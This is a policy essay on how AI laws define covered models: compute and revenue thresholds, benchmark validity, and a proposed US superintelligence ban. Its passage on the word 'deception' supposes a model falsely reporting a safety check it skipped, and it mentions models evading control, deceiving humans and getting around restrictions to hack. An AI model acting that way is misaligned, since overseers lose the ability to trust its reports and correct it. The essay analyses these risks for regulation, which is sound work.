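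The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a federal regime. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 and adds spending to the company condition. Over the previous 36 months, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor. For "very large" developers, a licensed outside organisation would also assess whether the safeguards are adequate.

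| Rule | Status | Compute threshold | Company condition for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Enforceable since August 2026 | 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | None |
| California SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, then amended in 2026 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
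| FRONTIER Act | Referred to House committees in July 2026 | 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

### The evidence against compute

In July 2024, only one model available in the EU had officially passed 10^25 operations, though outside estimates put a few others above it. By May 2026, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a second-hand report that may not be reliable. "Only a handful" have passed the American threshold of 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

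A growing number of models above a threshold doesn't prove that the threshold is too low. If 200 models could each help someone attack a power grid, a regulator should want to hear about all of them. The growing number is more of a problem for the EU, because its underlying standard is relative to the most advanced models. Training with 10^25 operations put a model in that group in 2023, but it no longer does. Heim and Koessler read the Act as referring to a group that changes over time, so the Commission would have to change the threshold too.

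Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations by using 1.25 × 10^25, far below the American threshold. A regulator who lowered the threshold to keep up would also bring in many small developers who could now afford such training. Cheaper chips also increase the number of developers covered, though they don't change what a given number of operations can achieve.

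Heim and Koessler accept that there are good reasons to raise or lower a threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so if someone found a cheap way to train dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

Distillation is a harder problem, because a developer can use it deliberately to stay below a threshold. The argument that evasion puts developers at a disadvantage assumes that training methods stay fixed, but a developer with access to a large model can change the method. The Commission's counting rules deal with only part of this. A developer who uses one model to generate training data for another must count the compute spent on generating the data, unless the data are publicly accessible, but not the compute spent on training the first model. A small model could therefore gain much of a large model's ability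 and still stay below 10^25. If one company built both, regulators would at least know about the large one, but if another company did the distilling, regulators might not know that it had a capable model.

It is also hard to decide whether to count computation after pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe that phase and later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total. But they also cited estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This is probably the better choice now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

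Neither approach counts the computation a model does when it answers a question. That computation would be hard to include because it depends on how the model is used and how much of it users will pay for. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually, but they wrote in 2024, shortly before reasoning models came onto the market, and their forecast now looks less reliable.

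Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made a broader objection the same year. In Heim and Koessler's account, she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They concede much of the first point and cite her when they call the proxy crude. But they reply that she overlooks the threshold's purpose as a filter, which doesn't have to be exact if a closer examination follows.

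This answers about half of the objection. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold pays for some tests and paperwork, and the model can be exempted from further requirements after the closer examination, but a dangerous model below the threshold never gets that examination. Specialised biology models are an obvious concern, since they generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose ones. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for these models, because researchers know little about how they scale and a low threshold would cover many laboratories.

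The reply to Hooker therefore works better for some laws than for others. In the EU, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model that falls below the computing threshold, if it finds out about the model. Under the definitions in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, however dangerous it is.

### Regulating the company

A regulator could also set rules for the companies that build AI models instead of sorting the models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and suggested that a company's duties could depend on how much it spends on AI research and development.

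Company thresholds avoid several of the problems with counting operations. A company's spending appears in its accounts, which auditors already check. The total can include distillation, reinforcement learning and failed experiments, so a developer gains nothing by shifting effort from one stage of training to another. Company thresholds also remove the need to decide whether an update produced a new model.

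Company rules also suit the dangers that arise before a model's release. Good security and honest incident reporting depend on how a company operates, so it makes sense to require them of the company. The Illinois text already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

Legislators also have a political reason to take this approach, because they want to reassure small companies that the rules aren't meant for them. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

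Whether the law measures revenue or spending affects which developers it covers. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very capable model and still have almost no revenue, so in Illinois it would have only the lighter duties. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if it meets both a revenue condition and a spending condition. A laboratory that spent $5 billion over three years and earned $40 million would therefore not count as large, although it would if the law measured spending alone.

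The main weakness of company thresholds is that a small company can have a dangerous model. It might have distilled one, trained a specialised biology model, or modified a model that someone else released for download. A big budget is also weak evidence of danger. For example, a bank could spend heavily on fraud detection without building anything that could help a terrorist.

The American rules exempt the bank because their company conditions apply only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. But this means a developer avoids the heavier duties if it falls short on either measure, as would a start-up with a huge model but too little revenue, or a rich company with only small, specialised models. If either condition were enough, the rules would miss fewer dangerous developers but burden more harmless ones, including the bank.

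### The judgement behind the number

Legislators chose compute because it tracks capability, so whoever sets the number has already made a judgement about capability. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this. They think a regulator in 2024 should have chosen 10^25 only if she had concluded that models like GPT-4 needed oversight, and 10^26 only if she thought that no existing model had worrying abilities. Either way, she would first decide which abilities worried her and then look up how much compute it took to produce them.

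In the EU this judgement comes up again whenever a developer contests the presumption. The operation count determines who has to start the argument about what the model can do, but the Commission still has to decide which abilities matter and how to compare them with those of the most advanced models.

American legislators have left much of the judgement about capability thresholds to developers. The Illinois text requires each large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement, but federal officials would set minimum standards for the frameworks. Legislators listed the harms they fear, such as cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developers' control. For biological and other weapons, the Illinois text specifies a level of help, "expert-level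 assistance", but each company must decide how to test for it and which result should count as a warning.

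## The objection that measurement brings the disputed concepts back

To test for "expert-level assistance", a developer in Illinois must decide what experts contribute, which tasks would show it, and how often a model must succeed to cause concern. Some critics of measurement think that every capability threshold requires judgments like these. In their view, a legislator who replaces a disputed concept with a test hands the dispute to whoever writes the test, who may settle it without telling anyone.

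At full strength, the objection makes four claims:

- Nobody can choose the tasks for a test without a view of which abilities matter.
- Nobody can infer an ability from a score without a theory that links the two.
- Words such as "autonomy", "deception" and "general" have philosophical content, and the author of a test protocol has to pick one meaning.
- The passing mark expresses a view about how much risk is tolerable.

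If all four are true, a capability threshold might depend on as many contested ideas as a definition of intelligence does, and make them harder to see. But a critic could be right about the passing mark and wrong about the theory, so each claim needs its own test. The EU's phrase "significant generality" is a good example because the European Commission has published the steps it took to turn the phrase into a number.

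### How "significant generality" became a number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set two conditions for identifying such models: more than 10^23 training operations, and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission explains that it thought listing the abilities a model must have was infeasible because general-purpose models vary so much.

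The number comes from the Act's explanatory preamble, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as significantly general. The Commission converted parameters into operations, in most cases with a standard approximation for language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission estimated the operations used to train eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, and concluded that 10^23 was typical. In its public consultation it had proposed a lower threshold, and its examples had included several models trained with fewer operations. It then dropped those examples because academics and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. So the threshold rose because officials had reconsidered whom to regulate,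 not because of any new finding about generality.

The conversion also changed which models count. One of the eight has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, so it falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 operations. The preamble's wording would have favoured counting the larger model instead.

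The list of output types reflects the European Commission's view that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. The list also includes image and video generators, although the Commission accepts that they typically have a narrower range.

| System | Meets both conditions? | General-purpose, in the Commission's view? |
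|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text, 10^24 operations | Yes | Likely |
| Language model with a narrow range of tasks, 10^22 operations | No | No |
| Speech transcriber, 10^24 operations | Yes | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Music generator that sings lyrics, 10^24 operations | Yes | No, if it can only make music |
| Chess or weather model, 10^24 operations | No | No, if it can do only that |
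| Language model with 3.8 billion parameters, 7.5 × 10^22 operations | No | Not stated |
| Language model with 600 million parameters, 1.3 × 10^23 operations | Yes | Not stated |

The speech transcriber meets both conditions, and the Commission excludes it only by returning to the Act's wording and noting that the transcriber performs a narrow set of tasks. Someone therefore still has to decide what counts as a single task. A program that transcribes forty languages, court hearings and medical dictation could count as performing one task or many, depending on how one divides the work.

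### Which tasks to choose

The Commission could have measured generality directly. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited outside experts to develop methods for classifying models, and their work informed the guidelines. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, took their starting point from human psychology. They drew on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which places a general intelligence factor above ten broad abilities and more than seventy narrow ones. From an adaptation of this theory for AI, they took 14 abilities and selected four as the most relevant:

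- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They left out abilities such as planning, navigation, social interaction and judging one's own confidence. They acknowledge that a different selection may be defensible, and that some researchers think the underlying theory neglects creativity and practical problem-solving.

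The claim about choosing tasks is clearly right about this method. A regulator who adopted it would base EU law on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists still dispute. Burden and colleagues also point out that deciding what a "wide range" of tasks is requires deciding what counts as a task, which is the difficulty with the transcriber.

An evaluator testing for a specific danger can start from the danger itself. To find out whether a model could attack a power grid, she can study how people attack power grids and base her tasks on that. Her choice of danger still reflects a view of what matters, since she could have tested whether the model spreads false rumours about elections. But this is a view about harm, which legislators have to form anyway, and it doesn't require her to decide whether attention and reasoning are separate abilities.

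Researchers who study benchmarks broadly support the claim that every choice of tasks involves values. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks. They concluded that no benchmark is neutral, because its designers always combine technical decisions with normative ones. They also found practical flaws, such as poorly documented data, test questions that leak into training data, and developers who game the results. The reviewers work at the Joint Research Centre, which advises on the AI Act, and the Act names benchmarks as a way to assess high-impact capabilities.

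However, the review by Eriksson and colleagues can't show how common the flaws are. They started from well-cited critical papers, followed the citations, and kept only publications mainly about the limitations of benchmarks, so the review will include few favourable assessments.

### From a score to an ability

Psychologists faced the problem of inferring an ability from a score long before AI researchers did. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that testers need to investigate construct validity whenever no outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality they want to measure. They described an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A psychologist can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting the scores. But if the psychologist says that the test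 measures proneness to anxiety, a colleague can reply that it might measure academic ambition. The psychologist then needs other evidence, for example that the scores also match friends' ratings of how tense each student is and are unrelated to the students' career plans.

A tester can avoid this problem in two ways. She may care only about an outcome that the score predicts. An employer, for example, doesn't care whether his workers can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something he does care about. Or she may test a sample of the behaviour she is interested in. If a model breaks into a replica of a hospital's network, she needs no theory to conclude that it can break into that replica.

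Both ways have limits for a regulator. To show that scores predict harm, she would need records of harm, and hardly any exist for catastrophes. She can learn about the replica from a sample of behaviour, but she wants to know about thousands of networks that nobody has tested. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty in clinics, where a counsellor often has to forecast how someone will behave in a new situation and so relies on a general construct such as anxiety. The equivalent construct for the regulator would be "hacking ability".

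Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this way of thinking to computer systems. They call the link between an unobservable construct and observable data a measurement model. It always contains assumptions, and wrong assumptions can hurt people. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a system that measures an employee's quality by past salary. Such a system would rate people as worse workers because a previous employer had underpaid them.

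For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested, so about 40% of all the articles gave a widely agreed definition. Just over half offered evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

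These figures are worrying, but they describe academic benchmarks. The sample omits tests that AI companies released without formal peer review, which probably include many of the tests for dangerous abilities. The reviewers' judgements were also only moderately consistent. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

Bean and colleagues also show that a benchmark that is valid for a modest claim can be weak support for a more ambitious one. They consider GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, although leaked questions have probably inflated scores over time. They are less comfortable with its use as a test of logical reasoning.

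Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" match how benchmarks rank models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with unreliable or uninformative rankings, and compared the rankings from the rest. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than a reasoning test agrees with a knowledge test, but often they didn't. One possible explanation is a general factor that raises a model's scores on almost everything, which the analysis didn't remove. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI model to grade free-form answers also predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they were supposed to measure the same thing.

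A law that referred to a model's "reasoning score" would therefore have a very weak basis. The results apply less to a test of hacking, because Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that required more than one exchange with the model, and breaking into a network takes many steps.

Critics shouldn't demand a perfect test either. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown, even though Cronbach and Meehl published their advice on validation in 1955. This doesn't excuse a bad AI test, but it suggests that waiting for a fully validated one could take a very long time.

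The claim about inference is correct whenever a regulator wants to know about situations that nobody has tested. But she may need only a fairly ordinary theory, such as an account of how far success against a replica carries over to a defended network. Security researchers can test and improve such an account. They need a theory of intelligence only if the law refers to something like reasoning or generality.

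### "Autonomy", "deception" and "general"

Engineers usually call a system autonomous to the extent that it works without human help. Many moral philosophers use the word in a more demanding sense, for an agent that governs itself by principles it accepts. An evaluator who times how long a model can work unaided has chosen the engineers' meaning, and most readers of her report won't notice that she chose one. In the EU, that choice could have legal effects. The European Commission says a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when officials designate it as posing systemic risk, even though "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use the term inconsistently.

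"Deception" is harder, because on most philosophical accounts a deceiver intends to create a false belief. Suppose a model reports that it ran a safety check it had skipped. One evaluator might count every false report as deception, including honest mistakes. Another might count a report only if the model's written reasoning shows that it had registered the omission, and would then miss a model that leaves no such trace. The two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model had crossed the threshold. Executive Order 14110 listed the evasion of human control "through deception or obfuscation" as a danger without choosing between these readings.

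A legislator doesn't have to decide whether machines have intentions, though. Her bill could cover false reports that make it harder for people to correct or shut down a system, whatever produced them. If philosophers objected that this doesn't define deception, she could accept the objection and use another word.

Problems arise when people use one word for different things without checking. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently. They don't conclude that the tests are bad, since a concept like bias may have several dimensions, but a test's label can still mislead. For example, BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, describes a situation such as Maria and John often going to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell.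 A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy scores correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore truthfully report progress on this "bias" test when its model had mostly become better at reading.

One pair of labels, "refusal" and "over-refusal", did much better. Researchers introduced over-refusal tests, which measure whether a model turns down harmless requests, because existing refusal tests couldn't detect that fault. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, as expected if the tests measure different things. This is only one example, but it suggests that evaluators can separate concepts when they say clearly what they are looking for.

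So whoever writes a protocol has to pick a meaning, but can state it openly. "General" is the most difficult of these words, because stating a meaning openly doesn't settle how to count tasks.

### The passing mark

After choosing the four abilities, Burden and colleagues had to decide how measurements would determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. They rate each test question by how much of an ability it demands, and define a model's level on that ability as the demand at which it succeeds half the time. They average the model's four levels and compare the result with a cut-off. They tried several ways of averaging on 15 models, which made little difference, but the choice of cut-off made a large difference. By the plain averages in their table, eight of the 15 models would count as general-purpose at a cut-off of 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one at 4.5.

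They suggest that a cut-off of 4.0 matches what users and experts intuitively consider general-purpose, and mention OpenAI's GPT-4o as a model that qualifies. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table, so it would narrowly miss. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered early versions of ChatGPT, scores 2.30 and wouldn't have qualified at any cut-off they discuss. Many people would find that strange for a program that wrote poems, computer code and cover letters. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong will probably want to lower the cut-off, which would mean fitting it to an intuition about which models are general.

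Burden and colleagues don't recommend a fixed threshold, and describe it as a tool that lets policymakers adjust how strict the definition is. A companion study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to measure high-impact capabilities, but leaves the threshold to the enforcement authority on grounds of law, policy and risk.

Even the convention of measuring performance at a 50% success rate involves a choice. That rate may sensibly describe typical performance, but a regulator worried about weapons would want to know about far lower rates, because a user could try ten times if a model could complete a crucial step towards a weapon in one attempt out of ten.

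The claim about the passing mark is therefore true, and a better test would not change that. It is also true of the blood alcohol limit, which people accept without a theory of drunkenness. The number chosen for "significant generality" mostly reflects a view about how many developers should have to do the paperwork, and only indirectly a view about danger.

### Measuring before the theory is settled

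Defenders of measurement can answer that scientists have often measured things they couldn't yet define. People built useful thermometers before physicists agreed on what heat was. Cronbach and Meehl use this example themselves. The idea of temperature began with the observation that some things feel hotter than others, and people at first trusted a column of mercury only because it roughly agreed with touch. But different observers got the same reading from it, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time. Scientists had come to trust the thermometer over touch by the time the kinetic theory, which explains heat through the motion of particles, accounted for why mercury expands.

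The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang studied the difficulty behind this success in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms seems to require a thermometer that already works. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem without relying on a theory of heat. He compared thermometers of the same type with one another and distrusted any type whose members disagreed. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. Chang calls this kind of progress iterative, since scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can then correct the first.

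This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that measurement must wait for a finished theory, but it gives less support to current AI tests. Desai and colleagues tested benchmarks roughly as Regnault tested thermometers, and many of the safety benchmarks failed. AI evaluators also lack a reference as stable as a melting point, because the models change every few months. And a developer can train a model with the test in mind, whereas a thermometer manufacturer can't change how mercury behaves to get a lower reading.

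Cronbach and Meehl's other example, Alfred Binet's early intelligence test, should make legislators more cautious. The test earned its reputation because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists believed the test and looked for another explanation for the teachers' opinions. A test can gain this kind of authority because it deserves it or because people have stopped checking it. A law that tied duties to an early AI test would give officials a reason to stop checking too soon.

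### Defining a quantity by its procedure

The physicist Percy Bridgman offered a more radical solution in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which people measure it. Length, for example, is what one gets by laying down a ruler in the prescribed way. On this view, "significant generality" in the AI Act would mean more than 10^23 computing operations and the right kind of output. The score and the ability would be the same thing, so no theory would be needed to connect them.

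Philosophers have found serious faults in this position. If a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, then length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are two different quantities, as Bridgman accepted. Two tests of hacking would also measure two different things, and nobody could call a revised test better than the old one, because it would define something new. Nor would it make sense to say that a test gives the wrong answer. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about hunger. An experimenter can define hunger as the number of hours since an animal last ate, but most researchers mean something more by it, and would notice that an animal that had been running all day needed food sooner.

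The Commission evidently isn't following Bridgman, because it allows exceptions in both directions. It says that a transcriber can meet both conditions and still lack generality, which assumes that generality is something other than the conditions. Legislators who want certainty could deliberately take Bridgman's approach, as American states do when they define frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations. The law then doesn't cover a model below that threshold, however capable it is.

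### What a legal definition has to justify

Bridgman's idea works better in law, because a statutory definition doesn't claim to report what a word really means. When a legislature sets the voting age at 18, it isn't asserting a theory of maturity, so a mature 17-year-old doesn't prove it wrong. But the legislature should give people a reason for choosing 18 over 12 or 40. Bommasani and colleagues take this view of AI thresholds, which they call "often imperfect but necessary" tools. They advise policymakers to start by stating clearly what outcome they want, and to replace a metric that stops serving that outcome rather than merely adjust the number.

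On this approach, the 10^23 threshold is judged by whether it puts the duties on the right developers, rather than by whether it captures generality. Developers whose models exceed it must, among other things, document their models for the companies that build products on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission says that those companies need the documentation to understand the models they rely on, and that it counts operations to spare developers a complicated assessment.

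These are respectable reasons, but the threshold doesn't fit them perfectly. A small model that thousands of companies have built into their products might matter more for this purpose than a large one that few people use, and a count of operations doesn't measure use. A critic can make this argument without mentioning intelligence, and officials could answer it with evidence about who uses which models.

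The Commission also has less freedom than a legislature. The Act contains the words "significant generality", and the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of them, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret them differently. A legislature could avoid that problem by writing the operation count into the definition, but it would then have to pass a new law whenever the count became outdated.

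Even a carefully drafted rule will leave some cases in doubt. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that every general rule has an "open texture". A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and no drafter can foresee every such case. Numerical thresholds have the same problem. The Commission found it infeasible to list every activity that counts towards training operations, and it accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. One of its eight examples, an image generator, comes out at about 10^23, so an acceptable estimate could put it on either side of the threshold.

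Hart's argument rebuts the complaint that a threshold leaves borderline cases, since a rival rule would have some too. But he assumed that a rule also has a core of settled cases. "Significant generality" probably has one, because nearly everyone would agree that a chatbot which translates, writes code and drafts contracts is general and that a chess program isn't. It is much less clear that "intelligence" has such a core, because informed people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

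### Theory and judgement

Much of the objection's force comes from treating dependence on a theory of intelligence as the same thing as dependence on judgement. A theory of intelligence is a claim about which mental abilities exist and how they relate to each other, such as the claim that a general factor sits above ten broad abilities. A judgement here is a choice about what to protect, how much risk to accept, and who should bear the burden of precautions. Psychologists might one day use evidence to settle which theory is right. Evidence can inform a judgement about risk but can't replace it, because people who agree on the probability of harm may still disagree about whether that probability is acceptable.

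Every threshold requires judgement, including the compute and revenue thresholds that American states have adopted, but legislators can often avoid relying on a theory of intelligence. A legislator who writes about breaking into computer networks has to decide that such attacks matter and how much success is too much, and her advisers need some account of how test results carry over to real networks. If she writes about models that "match human intelligence", she also has to say which humans and which tasks, and she will probably need a theory of intelligence to defend her answer.

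The objection therefore gives lawmakers good reason to keep general terms out of a statute, but little reason to avoid measurement. It also gives them reason to make the judgements behind a threshold public. Burden and colleagues suggest that policymakers publish their chosen cut-off and the rationale for it, and Eriksson and colleagues want benchmarks to meet the same transparency demands as the models they evaluate. These steps would not end the arguments, but they would let someone who objects to a threshold identify the decision she disagrees with.

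The EU's example falls between these cases. The developer of an ordinary chatbot can use the Commission's two conditions to find out whether the duties apply, without any theory of what generality is. But the maker of the transcriber that handles forty languages, court hearings and medical dictation can avoid the duties only by persuading officials that all of this is one task.

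## Laws that define human-level or superhuman AI directly

Some lawmakers and campaigners want the law to name what they fear most, superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people in general and not only at particular tasks. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a federal bill that would permanently ban it. A law about hacking ability can leave "intelligence" undefined, but this bill depends on a comparison with the human mind, and people could go to prison depending on how a court interprets it.

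### Why name the danger

Each item on a list of dangerous abilities describes one way of doing harm. A system better than people at planning, research and persuasion might find a way that nobody had listed, or acquire an ability it lacked when evaluators tested it. Similarly, a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. People who want to name superintelligence in law think that tests for hacking or pathogen design cover particular dangers but don't measure the system's overall ability.

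A model could also stay below every threshold on a list and still be dangerous, because abilities can combine. For example, a model that is moderately good at hacking, good at impersonating people and able to work unsupervised for weeks might break into a network that it couldn't breach with any one of those abilities alone.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks." The treaty is based on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that building such a system with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Sen. Bernie Sanders's argument for banning superintelligence is about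 control. He asked whether people want a system that "could act independently of human control" once it is smarter than they are, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The idea has spread beyond Congress. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a British private member's bill against superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, which is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase.

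I think the argument succeeds in showing that general ability matters.

A statute on human-level or superhuman AI also needs a way to recognise it. The chess beginner can predict that he will lose because players have ratings calculated from many recorded games, but no comparable rating exists for general ability. Companies that agreed to Altman and Brockman's limits would need such a rating to know when they had reached the next step. The draft treaty uses a proxy, since governments would enforce the postponement largely by limiting training operations and tracking AI chips.

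### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model the same day, and Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The senator's office described the bill's target as "machines humans cannot control" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

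*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify it to do so. The second is that it can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U ...".

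Reports on the text the sponsors introduced on 23 September describe a higher threshold for the first alternative. Cappelletti describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes one that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. If matching human performance is no longer enough, and "a broad range" has become "most", the ban covers noticeably fewer systems.

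Besides the definition, the bill contains a compute threshold and a list of abilities. It would pause work on advanced AI systems, which Stan reports are those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), and the first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions.

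The list may have the most immediate effect of any part of the bill. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors said in a September press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing models. The press release doesn't bind a court, which might decide that "automate" means doing all of AI research without people. But Reason's conclusion is plausible, and a developer would be taking a serious risk by assuming it is wrong.

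Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The bill is very unlikely to pass in its present form. Republicans control Congress, and any bill that hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

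### Which humans, which tasks

Aguilera Briones observes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions of access and effort. The first alternative in the Sanders–Casar definition has the same gaps.

Whether a system counts as human-level can depend entirely on which humans it is compared with. Most adults can't write a computer program, so almost any chatbot beats the median adult at programming, but beating the median professional programmer is much harder. *Levels of AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2023) compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing would be compared with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. This is sensible for one task, but nobody is a competent programmer, translator, radiologist and tax lawyer at once. Across many tasks, a system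 could therefore fall short of "human" performance on this standard while being more versatile than any living person.

The choice of tasks matters as much. If a model beat people at 45 of the 100 cognitive tasks on an official list, it might well meet a definition that requires "a broad range" of tasks, but not one that requires "most". Someone could also change the result by splitting mathematics into twenty tasks and counting eyesight as one.

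Test conditions can also change a score greatly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects every company's model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state between requests, which let it carry its earlier reasoning forward.

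According to its summary, the bill covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the human level. Adding an adapter sounds like an easy modification, so the higher score is probably the relevant one. But this wording makes it harder for developers to know whether the bill covers their models, since they would have to consider what other people could add to a model as well as what it does now.

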